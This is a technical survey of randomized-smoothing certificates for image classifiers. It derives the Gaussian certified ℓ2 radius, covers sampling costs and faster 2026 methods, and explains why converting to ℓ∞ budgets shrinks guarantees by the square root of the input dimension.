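# Limits of query-based certification against ℓ∞ perturbations of high-dimensional inputs

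## What does a certificate built from a model's outputs guarantee?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The user runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input, counts the labels, and uses the counts to compute a distance within which the most common label must stay the same. Because the proof needs only the model's answers, it works on networks much too large for most other kinds of proof. The guarantee is weak against an attacker who can change every pixel of an image slightly, because the guaranteed distance then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pixels. Several theorems show that a different kind of noise cannot fix this. Those theorems cover proofs that use one particular kind of information about the model. This section defines that information and explains what the proof guarantees.

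### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet gave it a different label. They explain this using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ numbers by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the sum therefore grows with $n$, even though no single number has moved by more than $\epsilon$.

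The problem has not gone away, though it is uneven. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks that steer a model towards a chosen wrong target succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation sizes, and about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. (Both are small open models that take images together with text.)

Three norms are commonly used to measure how slight a change to an input is. For example, an input might have three numbers that change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.07. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04. The choice of norm hardly matters with three numbers, but a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, has 3,072. If an attacker shifts every one of them by 0.031,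 the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.031, while the ℓ2 norm is about 1.7 and the ℓ1 norm about 95. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a large total change if the attacker spreads it across many numbers.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this literature often writes budgets as fractions such as 8/255, which is eight steps on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for ℓ∞ on the grounds that a sensor or file discards anything finer than one step, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change in which every element is smaller than that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, later allowed changes of well over one step. They wanted a set of changes that captures visual similarity and used the ℓ∞ ball as a workable stand-in, with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the handwritten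 digits of MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under their hardest attack.

Work on proofs reports results at the smaller budget as well as the larger one. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses both, and describes 8/255 as "the amount typically considered in empirical works". Its best models had a proved error of at most 36% at 2/255 and 71% at 8/255, which is probably why work on proofs kept using the smaller budget. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, then fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. It relied on thresholds from earlier work at which the true label should not change. Attackers still use the convention. For example, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) keeps its changes within 8/255 when it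 targets large vision-language models.

These budgets are conventions, but they are achievable in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how close images with different labels come to each other. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255, so the ℓ∞ balls of that radius around the two images do not touch. The paper also proves that whenever classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes of size $r$. The measurement covers only finite datasets, and the proof does not show how to train such a classifier. Still, when a method fails to certify 8/255 on CIFAR-10, overlap between the classes is unlikely to be the reason, which leaves a fragile classifier or a loose proof.

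### From attacks to certificates

A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. Croce and colleagues describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's accuracy against the worst allowed change, and certificates as giving a lower bound. They left certificates off their leaderboard because the lower bounds are often far below the true figure. But a certificate covers every attack within the stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented.

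*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts certification methods by what their verdicts mean. When an adversarial example exists within the radius, a deterministic method always answers "not verified", while a probabilistic method does so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for a small $\alpha$ chosen in advance. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling, not from the input. The survey also separates complete methods, which answer "not verified" only when an adversarial example exists, from incomplete ones, which may fail to certify a safe input. Complete verification is NP-complete, so in the worst case its running time grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Incomplete methods avoid some of that computation by being looser.

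Certificates also differ in what the prover needs. Some methods need the network's weights, and bound what each layer can do to a perturbed input (a later section compares their results). Others need only to submit inputs and collect labels. This division nearly matches the one between deterministic and probabilistic certificates. The probabilistic methods in the survey all use smoothing, which requires only queries, and most of the deterministic ones use weights. However, at least one smoothing method, which uses a special discrete noise for ℓ1, gives a deterministic guarantee.

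### The smoothed classifier and the sampling procedure

The standard form of smoothing comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who sharpened earlier guarantees by other groups. Start with any classifier $f$, the base classifier. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and add independent Gaussian noise of that size to every number in the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often under this noise:

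$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big].$$

The top-class probability, $p_A$, is the probability of the winning label. If an attacker moves $x$ a short way, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it but still largely overlaps the old one. The outputs of $f$ in the overlap count towards the label probabilities at both points, so those probabilities cannot change much. If the winning label has a large enough lead at $x$, it therefore also wins at every nearby point, and the certified radius is a distance within which this is guaranteed. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that $g$ labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

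For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure, Certify, runs as follows.

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent label.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label comes back.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, a number that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
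4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and a radius, which grows with the bound and with $\sigma$. Otherwise abstain.

The sample has to be fresh because the label may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its probability. The threshold is one half because no other label can be as likely as one with more than half the probability. If the label comes back 99,000 times out of 100,000, the lower bound on its probability is about 0.989. If it comes back all 100,000 times, the bound is about 0.99993 rather than 1, because some rare noise might still produce another label. This limits the radius that sampling can certify. Even for a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, 100,000 queries certify an ℓ2 radius of at most about 3.8σ, and this limit rises very slowly with more queries.

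The 99.9% applies to each input separately, so up to ten false certificates over 10,000 test images would be consistent with the guarantee. This is why Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. They also worked out a correction and found that it makes a negligible difference.

Certification takes time because it needs many queries. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) speeds up the calculation when a user certifies many inputs with the same base model and the same noise. Predicting without a radius is much faster. With 100 queries, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and the smoothed classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 queries, it abstained on 1%.

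### Why the method caught on, and what it leaves uncovered

The guarantee holds for any $f$, whatever its architecture or number of layers, and proving it requires only the model's outputs. In 2019 that made smoothing the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. One of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 67% and 0.1% for random guessing. A change of ℓ2 length 1 can move a thousand of an ImageNet input's 150,528 numbers by 8/255 each. When the survey's leaderboard closed in 2022, smoothing was still the only approach with non-trivial certificates for inputs of that size.

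The guarantee applies to $g$, not $f$, so someone who certifies an image and then deploys the base network alone has no guarantee. The deployed system has to add the noise and take the vote for every prediction. The base network usually needs training on noisy images first, because even moderate noise makes images very different from the clean ones in an ordinary training set. A smaller gap remains because a deployed system can only approximate $g$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close to a tie, so that the system abstains much of the time.

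A certificate also does not mean that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Its output is certified everywhere and mostly wrong. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, and the radius then measures the distance back to the correct class. This does no harm on a benchmark, where the true labels are available and certified accuracy counts only correct answers. In use, a certificate guarantees that no change within the radius of the input *as received* would alter the label. Cullen and colleagues also argue that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples, so publishing them could weaken security. That is a good reason to keep certificates private, but it does not affect their mathematical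 validity.

### Zeroth-order information and the wider set of queried outputs

For each query, Certify discards the noise it added to the input and counts only the label the model returned. These counts estimate the probabilities $\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c]$ for each label $c$, at the clean input $x$, under the chosen noise. Li, Xie and Li call these probabilities zeroth-order information, and most smoothing certificates use nothing else. Their survey lists as one of the field's theoretical barriers that probabilistic certification from zeroth-order information "cannot certify high robustness against ℓ∞ adversary for real-world high-dimensional inputs".

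It is easy to read that sentence as a verdict on every method that only queries the model. It is narrower than that, because queries can reveal more than label probabilities. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, assume access to nothing but the labels that $f$ returns, and still obtain the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which is first-order information. For Gaussian noise their formula comes down to

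$$\nabla p_A(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\cdot \mathbf 1\{f(x+\varepsilon)=A\}\big].$$

The gradient estimate is the average of the noise vectors, with a zero in place of each one that produced another label, divided by $\sigma^2$. The pairs that Certify collects already contain everything this estimate needs. But the gradient has as many components as the input, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that this estimate needs a prohibitive number of samples to be precise, so they designed estimators for a few summary quantities instead.

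Extra information can also come from a second noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) queries the same base classifier under this second distribution and records how often it returns the winning label. The resulting probability comes from counting labels, as $p_A$ does, yet it falls outside zeroth-order information as defined here, which allows for only one noise distribution. The paper calls the proved limit the "ℓ∞ barrier" and proposes the second distribution as a possible way around it.

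## How large a radius can class probabilities justify?

Certify's last step converts a probability into a radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise, the class probabilities at $x$ alone cannot justify a larger radius. To prove this, they find the most fragile base classifier that fits those probabilities and calculate how far the input must move before the majority label under noise changes.

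### The most fragile classifier

Let $X$ be the original input $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, and $Y$ is $x+\delta$ plus noise from the same distribution. The user samples $f(X)$ to learn how often it equals the winning label $A$, but the certificate depends on how often $f(Y)$ equals $A$.

Many different classifiers have the same $p_A$. Imagine an opponent who can pick any of them, and who wants $A$ to come up as rarely as possible after the move:

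$$\min_f\ \Pr[f(Y)=A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[f(X)=A]\ge p_A.$$

If $A$ keeps its majority even under the opponent's choice, it also keeps it under the real base classifier, whatever that happens to be.

The opponent has to label a region of input space $A$ so that it contains $X$ with probability $p_A$ and contains $Y$ with the lowest possible probability. The best points to include are likely under $X$ and unlikely under $Y$. So the opponent should rank points by the ratio $\mu_Y(z)/\mu_X(z)$, where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the densities of $X$ and $Y$, and label them $A$ from the lowest ratio upwards until the region contains $X$ with probability exactly $p_A$. We call this region $S$ and the ratio at its edge $t$.

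This is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 for the problem of deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. To see that $S$ is optimal, suppose the opponent removes the label $A$ from some points inside $S$ and gives it to some points outside. The ratio is at most $t$ inside $S$, so removing points lowers the probability of $A$ under the other distribution by at most $t$ times their probability under $X$. The ratio is above $t$ outside $S$, so adding points raises it by more than $t$ times their probability under $X$. The opponent has to add at least as much probability under $X$ as was removed, so the swap never lowers the probability of $A$ under the other distribution.

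For two Gaussians the ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Only the term $\delta\cdot(z-x)$ varies with $z$, and it measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. $S$ is therefore a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The most fragile classifier returns $A$ on the near side and another label on the far side.

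### From the half-space to the radius

Since the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points along $\delta$ can carry an input across it. That part is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below $s$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse function. For the near side to hold a share $p_A$ of $X$, the boundary has to be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so afterwards

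$$\Pr[f^*(Y)=A]=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $f^*$ is the most fragile classifier. With two labels, $A$ wins as long as this is above one half, which gives the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

For example, if $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the boundary is about 1.16 from the input. An attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 can lower the probability of $A$ to 0.91 at worst, and one of length 1 can lower it to 0.63. An attack of length 1.16 could lower it to about one half, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

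With more than two labels, the opponent can also choose where to put a rival label $B$, which has probability $p_B$ at the original input. The same argument puts $B$ at the opposite end, where the ratio is highest, and its probability after the attack is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. $A$ stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

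If $B$ takes all the remaining probability, then $p_B=1-p_A$ and the general formula reduces to the two-label formula. Certify always makes this pessimistic assumption so that it has only one probability to estimate. The assumption reduces the certified radius only slightly when $p_A$ is high, but can reduce it a lot when the other votes are scattered. With $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.1$, the general formula gives $0.77\sigma$ and the two-label formula gives $0.25\sigma$. With $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.2$, the general formula still gives $0.29\sigma$, while Certify abstains. In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) estimates the gap between the top two labels directly. This helps mainly when there are few samples. As the sample grows, the results converge with those from bounding the two probabilities separately.

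### Why nobody can prove a larger radius

The half-space classifier has the observed probabilities, and its smoothed version changes its label as soon as the attack in that direction is longer than $R$. Someone who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ cannot rule out this classifier, so any certificate for a radius larger than $R$ would be false for at least one classifier that fits those probabilities.

The same construction works in every direction, so the perturbations that the class probabilities can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the calculation depends only on the Euclidean length of $\delta$. The formula does not contain the input dimension $d$, which matters only when converting the radius to ℓ∞.

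Cohen and colleagues prove the result tight only in the sense that every $\delta$ longer than $R$ defeats *some* classifier with these probabilities. That classifier is a half-space chosen for the direction of $\delta$, and it may be safe in most other directions. A given network may well be robust beyond $R$.

Smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change its predictions, and the certified radius is exactly the distance from the input to the decision boundary. This holds for every $\sigma$, because increasing $\sigma$ lowers $p_A$ by just enough to cancel the effect of the larger $\sigma$ in the formula.

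For neural networks, Cohen and colleagues measured the slack by searching for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius $R$. They used ImageNet images that a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ had labelled correctly and certified. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within $1.5R$ and on 53% within $2R$. No method could have certified this classifier at $2R$ on that 53%, even with full knowledge of the network. The other 47% are harder to interpret because the attack raised the network's average loss under noise, which is not quite the same as changing the majority vote, and a better attack might have succeeded on more of them.

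### What sampling costs

The derivation assumes that the user knows $p_A$, but Certify computes only a lower bound on it. This usually makes little difference. In the example above, a lower bound of 0.989 in place of 0.99 reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.15.

The loss is much larger when $p_A$ is close to 1. Suppose that all $n$ queries return $A$. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^n$. A user who accepts a failure probability $\alpha$ can therefore rule out every $p$ for which $p^n<\alpha$, and is left with

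$$p_A\ge\alpha^{1/n},\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

If all $n=100{,}000$ samples return the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ at $\alpha=0.001$ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. This is the largest radius Certify can return with these settings.

More queries raise the ceiling very little, because the tail of a Gaussian thins out so fast that each further step in $R$ needs a much smaller $1-p_A$. The ceiling is $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 queries and $4.3\sigma$ with a million. Doubling the ceiling from $3.8\sigma$ to $7.6\sigma$ would take about $5\times10^{14}$ queries. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, that many queries would take over two thousand years for one image. The failure probability also has little effect, since making it a thousand times smaller lowers the ceiling only from $3.8\sigma$ to about $3.6\sigma$.

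The ceiling on the radius at each noise level explains why published plots of certified accuracy against radius slope down gently and then drop straight to zero. With $\sigma=0.5$ the drop comes at a radius of about 1.9, so a certificate at radius 3 needs more noise. Cohen and colleagues reached radius 3 on ImageNet with $\sigma=1$, where certified accuracy was 12%. The classifier's ordinary accuracy at that noise level was 44%, compared with 67% at $\sigma=0.25$.

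### Earlier proofs gave smaller radii

Two groups had already proved guarantees for the same smoothed classifier. They used general-purpose measures of how different two distributions are, and these measures lose some of the detail in the exact ratio.

Lecuyer's group, who first proposed smoothing as a provable defence, used differential privacy. This is a theory from data protection that limits how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on a small part of its input. For Gaussian noise it guarantees that, for every label $c$,

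$$\Pr[f(X)=c]\le e^{\beta}\,\Pr[f(Y)=c]+\gamma,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, and the prover can make one smaller by making the other larger. Applying the inequality once to $A$ and once to $B$ shows that $A$ still wins if

$$p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+\gamma\,(1+e^{\beta}).$$

This is valid but loose, because the same two numbers must hold for every possible labelling of the inputs. In the example with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, it gives a radius of 0.28, about a quarter of the 1.16 that the same probabilities can justify. The standard privacy result also requires $\beta\le1$, so this radius cannot exceed about $0.57\sigma$, even when $p_A$ is exactly 1.

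Bai Li's group then used the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For the two Gaussians, it is proportional to $\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2$. Passing $X$ and $Y$ through a classifier cannot increase the divergence, so it also limits how much the label probabilities can change. The group calculated how large a change is needed before another label can win, which gave a radius much closer to the exact one. Their radius is still smaller because the limit allows some changes that no classifier could produce from these two Gaussians.

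The f-divergences are a broad family of measures closely related to the Rényi divergence. Li and colleagues compared a certificate based on f-divergences with the other two approaches on CIFAR-10. They used the same network architecture, training method and type of noise for all three, and certified 500 test images with 100,000 samples each. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Proof method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
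|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 34.2% | 14.8% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| f-divergence | 62.2% | 41.8% | 27.2% | 19.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Neyman-Pearson | 68.8% | 46.8% | 36.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 15.6% |

At radius 0.25, replacing the differential-privacy proof with the exact one doubles certified accuracy without any change to the classifier. For Gaussian noise, the exact formula already gives the largest radius that the class probabilities can justify, so a better proof cannot raise certified accuracy further. Later improvements came from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy inputs and so have a higher $p_A$. In the same survey, adding adversarial examples to training raised a different network's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 61.2% to 73.0%, and adding pretraining as well raised it to 81.8%.

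### Faster certificates

Three methods from 2026 reduce the number of times the user has to run the network. They change how the user estimates $p_A$ or how strong the guarantee is, but not the relation between $p_A$ and $R$. Even if the user knew $p_A$ exactly without running the network, they would only recover the radius lost to sampling.

*RRISE* uses vote counts from ordinary sampling to train a second network that predicts the smoothed class probabilities from the clean image. These predictions can be too high, so the method compares them with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images and finds an offset that covers the error on nearly all of those images. For a new image, it subtracts the offset from the prediction and applies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ to get the radius. One run of the second network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the original, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84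 percentage points of ordinary sampling with a fixed number of queries. After about 100,000 certified inputs, the computation saved exceeds the computation used for the initial sampling.

The guarantee is weaker than Certify's because it holds with high probability over a random choice of test image, so the errors could concentrate on certain kinds of image. Certify's failure probability applies to every image separately. The offset reduces the radius most where $p_A$ is high. For example, an offset of 0.01 lowers a prediction of 0.999 to 0.989 and cuts the radius from $3.1\sigma$ to $2.3\sigma$.

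In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate most of the network by a linear function near the input and calculate how noise would spread through it to the class scores, instead of running the network on noisy images. They then replace the distribution of scores with a simpler one that is quick to sample. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. The method needs the network's derivatives and its last-layer weights, so queries alone are not enough.

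The fast certificates from Lin and colleagues' method need caution because the confidence bound covers the error from sampling the simpler distribution, but not the error from using it in place of the real one. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius zero with $\sigma=0.5$, compared with 8.4% for ordinary smoothing. The ordinary smoothing figure used 100,000 noisy images per input, enough to estimate $p_A$ very accurately. If both figures refer to the same base network, most of the 85.4% cannot be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues define. The approximation may describe some other classifier, but it does not show that the usual radius was too small.

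Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explicitly relax the guarantee. They choose a radius in advance and use a quick test, such as whether the network's top score passes a threshold, to approve or reject each input. They set the threshold on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs are approved after an attack within the radius has changed their label. In their ImageNet experiment, that share was 5% and the radius was 0.14. The test takes one run of the network and choosing the label takes another 50, compared with 2,000 runs for ordinary smoothing. The test approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. When they sent the rejected images on to ordinary smoothing, the total rose to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

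## What happens when the radius is converted to ℓ∞?

The radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ limits the Euclidean length of an attack. An ℓ∞ attacker works under a different limit, $\epsilon$, on the change to each number. An inequality connects the two:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{d\,\epsilon^2}=\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

An attacker who changes each of the input's $d$ numbers by exactly $\epsilon$ moves it an ℓ2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, the most that an ℓ∞ limit of $\epsilon$ allows. An ℓ2 ball therefore needs a radius of at least $\epsilon\sqrt d$ to cover everything the ℓ∞ attacker can do, so a certified ℓ2 radius $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt d$. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this rule in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to convert their ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ ones.

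The allowed ℓ∞ changes form a cube around the input, and the ℓ2 ball must reach the cube's corners to contain it. In a square, a corner is 1.41 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side. The ratio is 55 for a cube with 3,072 dimensions and 388 for one with 150,528.

For Gaussian noise, the class probabilities cannot justify a larger $\ell_\infty$ radius than $R/\sqrt d$, although Salman and colleagues call the conversion "naive". The most fragile classifier with those probabilities can have its boundary facing a corner of the cube, and an attacker can then change its label by moving every coordinate by slightly more than $R/\sqrt d$.

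### The radius and noise that the usual budgets require

The table shows the ℓ2 radius needed for three common ℓ∞ budgets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With 100,000 queries, sampling limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$ even when every query returns the same label. The figure in brackets is the smallest $\sigma$ that could certify the needed radius under this limit.

| Dataset | $\sqrt d$ | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
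|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 0.11 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.88 (0.23) |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.11) | 1.74 (0.46) |
| ImageNet | 388 | 1.52 (0.40) | 3.04 (0.80) | 12.2 (3.2) |

On ImageNet, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole range from black to white, even if the base classifier never makes a mistake on the noisy images. If $p_A$ is 0.99, the required $\sigma$ rises to 5.2. Extra queries help little: with a million of them and no mistakes, $\sigma$ would still have to be 2.8. On MNIST, the usual budget of 0.3 requires an ℓ2 radius of 8.4 and a $\sigma$ of at least 2.2, so certification there is harder than the table suggests.

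With $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 queries, the largest ℓ∞ radius that Certify can return is about 35/255 on MNIST, 17/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5/255 on ImageNet.

The required radii are large partly because an ℓ2 ball that covers the ℓ∞ cube also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, and the certificate has to hold against those too. On CIFAR-10, the ball for 8/255 includes turning one black pixel white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and has ℓ2 length 1.73. On ImageNet, it includes turning a black 7×7-pixel patch white, which has length 12.1.

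### Two toy problems with the same top-class probability

Whether the conversion understates a classifier's true robustness depends on how the classifier uses the input. Two simple problems show the extremes.

In the first problem, every number is $0.5-a$ in a class A image and $0.5+a$ in a class B image, where $a$ is small. The classifier computes the average and returns A if it is below 0.5. Raising every number by $a$ brings a class A image to the boundary, and no smaller ℓ∞ change can do it, so the true ℓ∞ margin is $a$. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is $a\sqrt d$. Since the classifier is linear, smoothing certifies exactly that distance, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives the full ℓ∞ margin $a$ for any $d$.

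Heavy noise does little harm in this problem, because averaging $d$ numbers shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The top-class probability is

$$p_A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right).$$

With noise as large as $\sigma=5$, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of $a=8/255$ on an ImageNet-sized input requires a $p_A$ of 0.993. So high dimension does not by itself prevent smoothing from certifying that radius.

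In the second problem, the classes differ only in one coordinate, which is 0 in class A and 1 in class B. The classifier uses only that coordinate and returns A if it is below 0.5. The true ℓ∞ margin is 0.5 for any $d$. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is also 0.5, because the shortest attack changes only that coordinate. Smoothing certifies the full ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but converting it to ℓ∞ divides it by $\sqrt d$. The resulting radius is 0.009 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which is too small by a factor of 55, and 0.0013 for one the size of an ImageNet image, which is too small by a factor of 388.

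The conversion cannot treat the two problems differently because $p_A$ can be the same in both. Take $d=3{,}072$ and $\sigma=0.25$, and set $a=0.009$ in the first problem. Both decision boundaries are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the input, so both classifiers have $p_A=\Phi(2)=0.977$. One can change its label when every number moves by slightly more than 0.009, while the other keeps its label for changes of up to 0.5. A user who knows only that $p_A$ is 0.977 might have either classifier, so the certified ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed 0.009.

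Most linear classifiers fall between these extremes. Suppose a linear classifier gives the numbers in the input weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$, and its weighted sum is a distance $D$ from the threshold. The cheapest ℓ2 attack follows the weights and has length $D/\|w\|_2$. The cheapest ℓ∞ attack moves every number by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign, as in the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and needs steps of $D/\|w\|_1$. The true ℓ∞ margin is therefore larger than the converted one by a factor of

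$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}.$$

If a linear classifier gives equal weight to $k$ of its $d$ inputs and ignores the rest, its true ℓ∞ radius is $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the certified one. A classifier that uses a quarter of its inputs is therefore only twice as robust as its certificate, and one that uses 1% is ten times as robust. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian, the factor is about 1.25. A linear classifier has to ignore nearly all of its input before the conversion becomes very loose. Neural networks are not linear, so these ratios are only a guide, but they mean that a classifier with a small ℓ∞ certificate may actually be fragile.

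### Measured results up to 2022

Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 for two ways of training the same network architecture. Noise augmentation trains the network on noisy copies of the images. The other method, from Salman and colleagues, also attacks the smoothed classifier at each training step. It looks for a small change to the image that makes the smoothed classifier less likely to return the right label, choosing the direction of the change by averaging over up to eight noisy copies. It then trains the base network on noisy copies of the altered image.

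| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 29.0% | 49.6% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.8% | 25.4% |

Each figure comes from 500 test images, so the standard error is about two percentage points. The noise-augmentation column agrees with the Neyman-Pearson row in the earlier table of ℓ2 results, as expected, because the conversion only relabels the horizontal axis of the ℓ2 curve. Better training can raise the whole curve, and here it doubled certified accuracy at 8/255.

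At small radii, these converted certificates were once the best available. In 2019, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with an accuracy of 86.2% on unperturbed images. The best competing method that used the network's weights certified 63.6% and needed an ensemble of networks. Salman and colleagues chose the one of their trained models that scored highest at this radius, so it would not necessarily be the best at 8/255.

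Pretraining improves certified accuracy greatly at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 but barely at larger ones. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of almost exactly 1.75. At that radius, Salman and colleagues raised their certified accuracy only from 24% to 25% by adding pretraining on ImageNet and a large set of unlabelled images. By 2022 the best weight-based method on the survey's leaderboard had reached 40% at 8/255.

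The survey also compares MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, an average standard deviation of 0.75 per input value. The noise distribution was closely related to the Gaussian, and training encouraged the network to give the same answer under different noise. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 88.3% at a radius of 8/255 and 62.7% at 12/255. On CIFAR-10, it was 30.5% at 4/255 and 20.3% at 6/255.

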